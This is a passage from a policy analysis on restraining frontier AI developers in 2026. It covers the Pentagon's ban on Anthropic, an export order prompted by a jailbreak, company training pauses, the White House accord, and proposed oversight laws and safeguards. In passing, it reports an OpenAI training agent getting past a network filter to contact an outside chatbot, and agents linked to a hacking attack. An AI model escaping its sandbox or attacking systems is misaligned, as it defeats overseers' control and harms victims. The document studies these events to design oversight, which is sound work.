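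In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA now approves the individuals who do the delegated work, and their managers may not interfere with it. The FAA also took back one task, certifying that newly built aircraft are safe to fly. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults.

FAA officials first tried to return that task to Boeing in August 2023, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and had based their case for the 787 on three inspections, according to View from the Wing. Five months later, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the plan stopped. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that its quality findings over eight months were comparable whether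 it or Boeing issued the certificates, and it returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20, 2026.

Alternating the inspectors was a sensible test, and better than three inspections, but it provides little evidence about the part of delegation that failed, which was design approval. The certificate only confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design. The MCAS fault was in that design, so even a flawless inspection at the end of the production line would have passed both aircraft that crashed.

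### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

In 2026, attempts to restrain AI developers came from a customer, a trade regulator, the companies themselves and the White House. These attempts differed in how much they could stop and in whether anyone could appeal.

| Episode | Who could stop what | Authority | Reasons given | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban, from February 27 | The Pentagon could stop its own use of Anthropic's models and its contractors' use in defence work | Procurement laws | Anthropic's limits on military use | Federal courts, which disagreed |
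| Export order, June 12 | The Commerce Department could cut off foreign nationals | Export control law | National security, without details | Mainly negotiation |
| Company pauses, July to September | Each company could stop its own work | Ownership | Whatever the company published | None for outsiders |
| White House accord, September 29 | Each company's board could restrain its managers | A voluntary promise | Left to the company | None |

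Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on the company's court filing, the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

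On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate. On February 27, he and President Trump announced on social media that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) describes three kinds of government action that followed. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

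Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and one of the designations, and called the government's theory "Orwellian". On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic was losing business and could not recover the money from the government even if it won.

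Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public views, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

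On September 25 the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. It had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It saw no link between the ban and the company's public statements, contradicting the finding in California. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

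On October 13, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. On November 18, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

In this dispute, Anthropic could refuse to supply its model for two uses, and the Pentagon could refuse to buy it at all. Neither refusal slowed AI development, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers and Anthropic kept training models for everyone else. The ruling may still affect safety, because the restrictions that counted against Anthropic work the same way as other safeguards. A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests now has to consider whether a federal customer could call that manipulation.

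The courts gave Anthropic public reasons and a chance to answer them, which is more than it got in the other government action that year. But after seven months the courts had issued two conflicting rulings, and the ban on defence work had stayed in force throughout.

### The order of June 12

The government stopped a commercial release far more quickly in June. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so the order also covered foreign users in California. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers rather than try to separate them by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude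 Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique mainly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said a demonstration had found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

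Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that no developer can yet block every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new models. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials did not publish the evidence behind the order, so outsiders' only account of how serious the jailbreak was comes from the company, which wanted the recall reversed.

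The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again, according to DW. On June 30, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Alignment with a country's interests is much harder to test than alignment in the engineers' sense, and a future official could use the same phrase to demand that a model give different political answers.

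Anthropic had little hope of a quick appeal because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules for court review of federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the department that had imposed the order decided when to lift it.

Export controls take effect quickly, but they apply to the wrong part of the process. The June order restricted who could use two finished models. American staff could still use them inside the company and train their successors, so a similar order to OpenAI would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack a few weeks later. The order also took the models away from defenders who were using them to find and repair weaknesses.

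Trump chose a less restrictive approach for later models. That same month, he ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### The companies' own pauses

From July to September the developers stopped some of their own work. OpenAI halted its cybersecurity tests on July 20, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. On August 18 it reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

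On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. At the end of the month, it held back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

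These pauses covered training and internal use, which the export order did not. The companies also knew most about the danger and could act without anyone's permission. But each company decided for itself when to resume, and anyone who thought it had resumed too soon had nowhere to appeal.

Competition limits how long a company will wait. Anthropic warned prospective investors that its precautions might let less careful rivals improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that, according to the draft prospectus, the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, and its safety research competes with model development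 for computing power, money and staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the public version of the prospectus that the company will admit outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down alone.

Anthropic's contracts for computing power look like an even stronger pressure. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), the company's draft prospectus lists $518 billion of commitments, most of which it cannot cancel. They average roughly $50 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of about $46 billion. By November the total, including commitments further into the future, had reached roughly $900 billion, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026).

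The bills would not force Anthropic to end a short pause early. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts the amount due over the next 12 months at more than $70 billion, or about $6 billion a month. At the end of June Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at that rate if it had no other costs and no revenue. During a pause in training, the company could also use the machines to serve customers or for safety research. A year's pause would be harder to sustain, because by then every model on sale would be more than six months old, rivals would have had time to take the customers who wanted something newer, and the contracts would still have years to run.

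Investors have less direct control over Anthropic than over most public companies. The founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi. A trust set up to protect the company's public mission can choose most of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, hold large non-voting stakes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) values them at about $159 billion and $149 billion respectively. Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote to end a pause, but they can sell their shares. That would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the wealth of the people deciding whether to pause.

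So far investors have tolerated caution. Anthropic warned in its public filing that delays like the one to its next model's training could cost it revenue (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). Its shares still sold in November for $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and the offering raised $81.3 billion. But Anthropic had promised only short delays, so the price is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long one.

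OpenAI has postponed its share sale until at least 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the delay was to address safety concerns, though Yeni Şafak reports that the company also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. If Altman's stated reason was sincere, he expected public shareholders to make it harder for the company to be cautious.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and to make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system. The chief executive of Microsoft and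 the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court as a contract. It has no provision for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Boeing's delegated inspectors legally represent the FAA, which can withdraw their authority, whereas the accord's auditors work for the developer and report to its board. An auditor who found a serious danger could tell the committee, which could order the managers to stop, but the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop work.

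Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now prefers to artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump told them to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. The AEC had much the same duties, but the Force has no equivalent of the Joint Committee to supervise it.

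When the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, it gave itself 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting breaches and jailbreaks. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing released when Trump announced the group gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

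When the Force met the signatories on December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

Members of the Force do have legal powers through their other jobs. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, which might include one that announced a monitoring process and then ignored it. The Commerce Department could issue another export order. A developer that broke the accord could therefore face consequences, but it could not know in advance which official would act, under which law, or what that official would require.

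### Testing the brakes

The January deadline will show whether the companies have set up their committees, but not whether a committee would stop a profitable model. The committees' minutes would be better evidence of that. A committee that never overruled the company's managers during several years of serious warnings would probably not be an effective check on them. An outside authority would have to see the minutes, including those for cases in which the committee let the work continue.

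Drills would give quicker results. Inspectors could secretly plant evidence of a serious danger in a developer's test records, then measure how long it took to be discovered, how long the warning took to reach someone with the authority to stop the work, and how long that person took to stop it. They would also plant evidence that looked alarming but proved harmless on closer inspection, because otherwise a reviewer who stopped everything would get a perfect score. The same records could go to the developer's internal team, its chosen auditor and a government evaluator, which would be a fairer comparison than the FAA's alternating weeks, when each side inspected different aircraft. If the auditor missed dangers that the government evaluator caught, the developer's choice of auditor would be a likely reason.

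A drill cannot reproduce the pressure of a real decision, in which stopping might mean losing billions of dollars or a lead over China. To study decisions made under that pressure, researchers would need a record of every actual halt, including who ordered it and why, what work continued, how long any appeal took, and whether anyone fixed the fault before work resumed. They would also need to record serious warnings that did not lead to a halt, because a record of halts alone would omit the cases in which nobody stopped the work.

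## What each form would require of AI law

Federal officials used laws about purchasing and exports to restrain AI developers in 2026, because Congress had passed no law on how to develop frontier AI. Such a law would have to suit whoever builds the AI. A fine can hurt a company but barely affects a government laboratory, and a recall is useless against a model that nobody has released.

| | State programme | Firms releasing early | Licensed builders |
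|---|---|---|---|
| Who permits a large training run | A board with powers from Congress | The firm | The regulator |
| Who inspects | An official whom the project's leaders cannot dismiss | Outside auditors | The regulator's staff |
| Who must hear of a failure | The board, the inspector and a committee of Congress | The government and the victims | The regulator and the victims |
| What deters bad conduct | Dismissal, budget cuts and orders to stop | Fines, lawsuits and forced withdrawal | Loss of the licence |
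| What the rules miss | Private developers, and misuse by the government itself | Harm that spreads before anyone can respond | Developers below the threshold or abroad |

### Seven safeguards for a state programme

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on whether the US government should run such a project, but proposes seven ways to make one safer: rapid reporting, pause protocols, a board, audits, an intelligence office, research on verifying treaties, and a plan for AI that does AI research.

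Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in training scale, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from an agreed list. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who thought a decision was unsafe could raise it anonymously, through a representative, with a panel outside their chain of command.

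Any technical worker could halt a training run at once, though extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power. Teams would also have to present a safety case before training, after pre-training, before internal use, and before giving a model access to new systems or data.

A board of civilian experts would judge those cases, and work could continue only if a supermajority agreed. Congress would need to make the board's decisions binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, lacks that power, so the Energy Department can reject its recommendations. Under the new board, one team would audit the project's safety work and another would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. The team estimating the risk would not decide whether to accept it, because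 people who want to proceed tend to underestimate it.

The intelligence office would track rival countries and plan for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war, or an attempt by insiders to seize power. It would be separate from the builders, who could use exaggerated reports of a rival's progress to justify going faster. A national laboratory would look for ways to verify a treaty limiting AI, so that the government could stop without relying on trust that China would do the same. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden computation leaves no such physical trace in a data centre.

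The plan for automated research would limit AI systems' authority and how much they could speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause. A president racing a rival might waive the rules, but that would be harder if Congress had put them in a statute.

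### Why fines and lawsuits do little

Fining a federal laboratory would only move public money around, and lawsuits would put little more pressure on it. A 1946 law lets people sue the US government for negligence, but not over its officials' policy choices. In 1984 a federal judge ruled for families who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests in ten of 24 sample cases over cancers they blamed on fallout. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because it regarded the way officials ran the tests and warned the public as policy choices. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1990, almost four decades after the first Nevada test.

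Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, contractors that build military equipment to the government's precise specifications are also usually not liable for design faults.

Inspection therefore matters more in a state programme than in a private one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who examined spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in one night in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, would be safer from that pressure because its head serves for 15 years and can be removed only by Congress. However, the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a GAO inspector could report a danger but not order the project to stop.

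Someone in Congress would have to receive the report. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may inform only eight congressional leaders, who would have little time to read a safety case. A law could instead name a committee, give it technical staff with security clearances, and rotate its members. Without rotation, members might become promoters of the project, as those of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

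Existing law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a report would make a catastrophe less likely.

These safeguards would not stop the government from misusing a model that worked as intended. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategic decisions about using AI to others. If a president wanted to use the model against political opponents, the courts and Congress would have to rely on other laws to prevent it.

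### Rules that follow public money

The project's rules would not bind private developers outside it. The recombinant DNA guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 to govern genetic engineering, left a similar gap. They bound laboratories that took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon applied them to their own research. The penalty for breaking them was loss of funding, which could not deter a company without grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad genetically altered cells without his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his grants.

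Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, opened two months before the guidelines came out. In 1977 members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills on the subject, several of which would have covered private laboratories, but none became law. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever funded it.

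No disaster followed, but a government that relied on the same approach for AI would have less influence, because private investors fund most of the work. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, for example, was worth less than half a percent of its annual revenue in 2026.

### Rules for firms that release early

A firm that learns from its own failures needs rules that make it report them, pay for them and, if necessary, withdraw the product. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, contains several such rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as developers grow.

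All these developers would report critical safety incidents, such as theft of model weights or loss of control, to a new official in the Commerce Department. Those that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also report catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and have an independent audit every year. The largest would have to hire a licensed verifier who could access their records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

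The secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after new findings. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when the Commerce Department's order kept Fable and Mythos off the market.

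The secretary could use this power only against an extreme danger. The summary defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, but it would be hard to argue that the attack met the standard for an emergency order. The verifiers' standard is also loose, because they would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer can nearly always promise large benefits. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so the bill would largely not apply to a state programme.

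Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. A year of fines at the maximum rate would total $365 million, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, so a company could treat them as a cost of doing business. Defying an emergency order would carry a fine up to ten times as large, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

Other bills would fill some of the gaps. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two that would let victims sue the developers or operators of AI agents that hack their systems. But victims cannot sue over a break-in they never noticed, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached did not notice. The law would therefore also have to require developers to tell victims.

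The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A company that failed to obey could pay up to $20 million a day, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. Even a prompt shutdown would not stop people from running weights that had already been published or stolen.

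### Rules for licensed builders

A licensing law has to specify which activities need a licence. Belfield would base this on computing power, because officials can know how large a training run will be before it starts, while the model's abilities may become clear only afterwards. At first, developers would have to notify the government of runs above 10²⁶ operations. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need approval for each run.

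A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a quarter of that in two years and need no licence. The regulator would therefore need the power to lower the threshold, but under the FRONTIER Act officials could only raise it. A licence for training alone would also not cover dangers that arise after training, so the developer should need further approval before using a model widely inside the company or letting it act on outside systems.

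The regulator would have to catch developers who trained without a licence. Belfield suggests that auditors of large data centres receive usage reports and send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was calculating.

Judging a safety case is harder. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate such a figure, so an AI regulator would rely heavily on the judgement of its staff. The commission has nearly 3,000 employees for the 54 nuclear power plants it oversees, or about 55 per plant, though some work on other uses of nuclear material. A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer sites to cover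 but need people whom the developers also want to hire.

Congress could let the regulator pay more than ordinary government salaries, as bank regulators do, and charge developers for the cost, as the nuclear commission charges its licensees. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Staff would need to understand catastrophic risk as well as AI, since a survey of 111 AI experts found that most had never heard of basic ideas about such risk. The law would also have to guarantee the regulator's staff the full access that voluntary evaluators have not always had.

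The United States has no such licence. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model reviews states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. A 2025 Senate bill came closer. The bill, as published on Congress.wiki, would ban deploying an advanced AI system unless the developer had met the bill's obligations, and set a fine of at least $1 million a day. It would also create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. The ban would apply only after training, when someone could already have stolen the model.

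### What current law covers

Outside China, the European Union has the strongest enforcement powers over AI developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, restrict its availability in the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

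These powers depend on a model reaching the European market. Developers of such models must consider risks that arise during development, but the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or affect people's rights. These rules probably would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, an exemption that would cover much of a European state programme.

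California's SB 53 covers more of what companies do internally but gives officials less power. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those risks every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no official can stop a training run or a release. Stolen weights or a loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they lead to death or bodily injury, a condition that does not appear in the FRONTIER Act's summary.

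New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan names both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as targets of a clause limiting state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. None of those subjects involves asking permission to train or release a model.

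California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI developers. Developers could then have used the certificate as a defence if sued for harm. This would have rewarded firms for accepting outside inspection, but victims would have borne the losses from a certifier's mistakes.

| Law | Training | Internal use | Release | Can officials stop it? |
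|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly, for models meant for the European market | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, on the European market |
| California SB 53 | No approval needed | Yes, through risk reports | Yes, through published reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No approval needed | Much as in California | Yes, through published reports | No |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, through reports and in an emergency | Yes | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |

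### Federal action since October

The Trump administration has added offices since October but has not imposed new duties on developers. On November 5 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its investigations and lawsuits involving AI, according to National Law Review. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. Such a body could act quickly, but its members would be writing their own rules.

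Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, starting in January, in the midterm elections, and Trahan was already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

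The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. Trahan's November revision would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). New York could then keep a shorter reporting deadline, for example, but developers could still face different rules in different states.

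Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista, and could veto the bill. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, Democrats would need the support of 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

### Taking control of a private developer

A government that wanted a state programme would have to take control of people, chips and models that now belong to companies. The Defense Production Act would give it some of this control without buying the companies. The Act lets the president make companies accept contracts that national defence requires and direct how suppliers distribute scarce goods. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the power over distribution to reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders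 would keep their shares, but the companies would lose most of their business. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act permits this use, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The Act does not allow the president to seize a company. The original 1950 version let the government requisition property, but that power ended in 1953. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills without relying on a statute, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not given him the power to do so.

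Export controls only restrict access to a model, though Greenberg Traurig points out that they may also cover customers' software that sends requests to it automatically. The controls give the government no right to the weights or the researchers' work, but it can use the threat of an order in negotiations.

Congress could pass a law to take over a company, but the Constitution requires compensation, normally at market value. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn, which is about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. Taking only the weights would still require compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. The researchers could also resign immediately after a takeover.

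The government could take temporary control instead. It ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920 and paid the owners rent based on the railways' average income over the previous three years. That formula suited railways with steady profits. An AI company that had lost money for three years would get nothing under it, and its owners would sue for more.

A safety order usually costs the government much less, because courts do not treat every loss from regulation as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Judges weigh how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the kind of action the government took. A 45-day halt while engineers repaired a dangerous model would be fairly easy to defend under that test, but an order that kept the model from its owner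 indefinitely while the government used it would look much more like a seizure.
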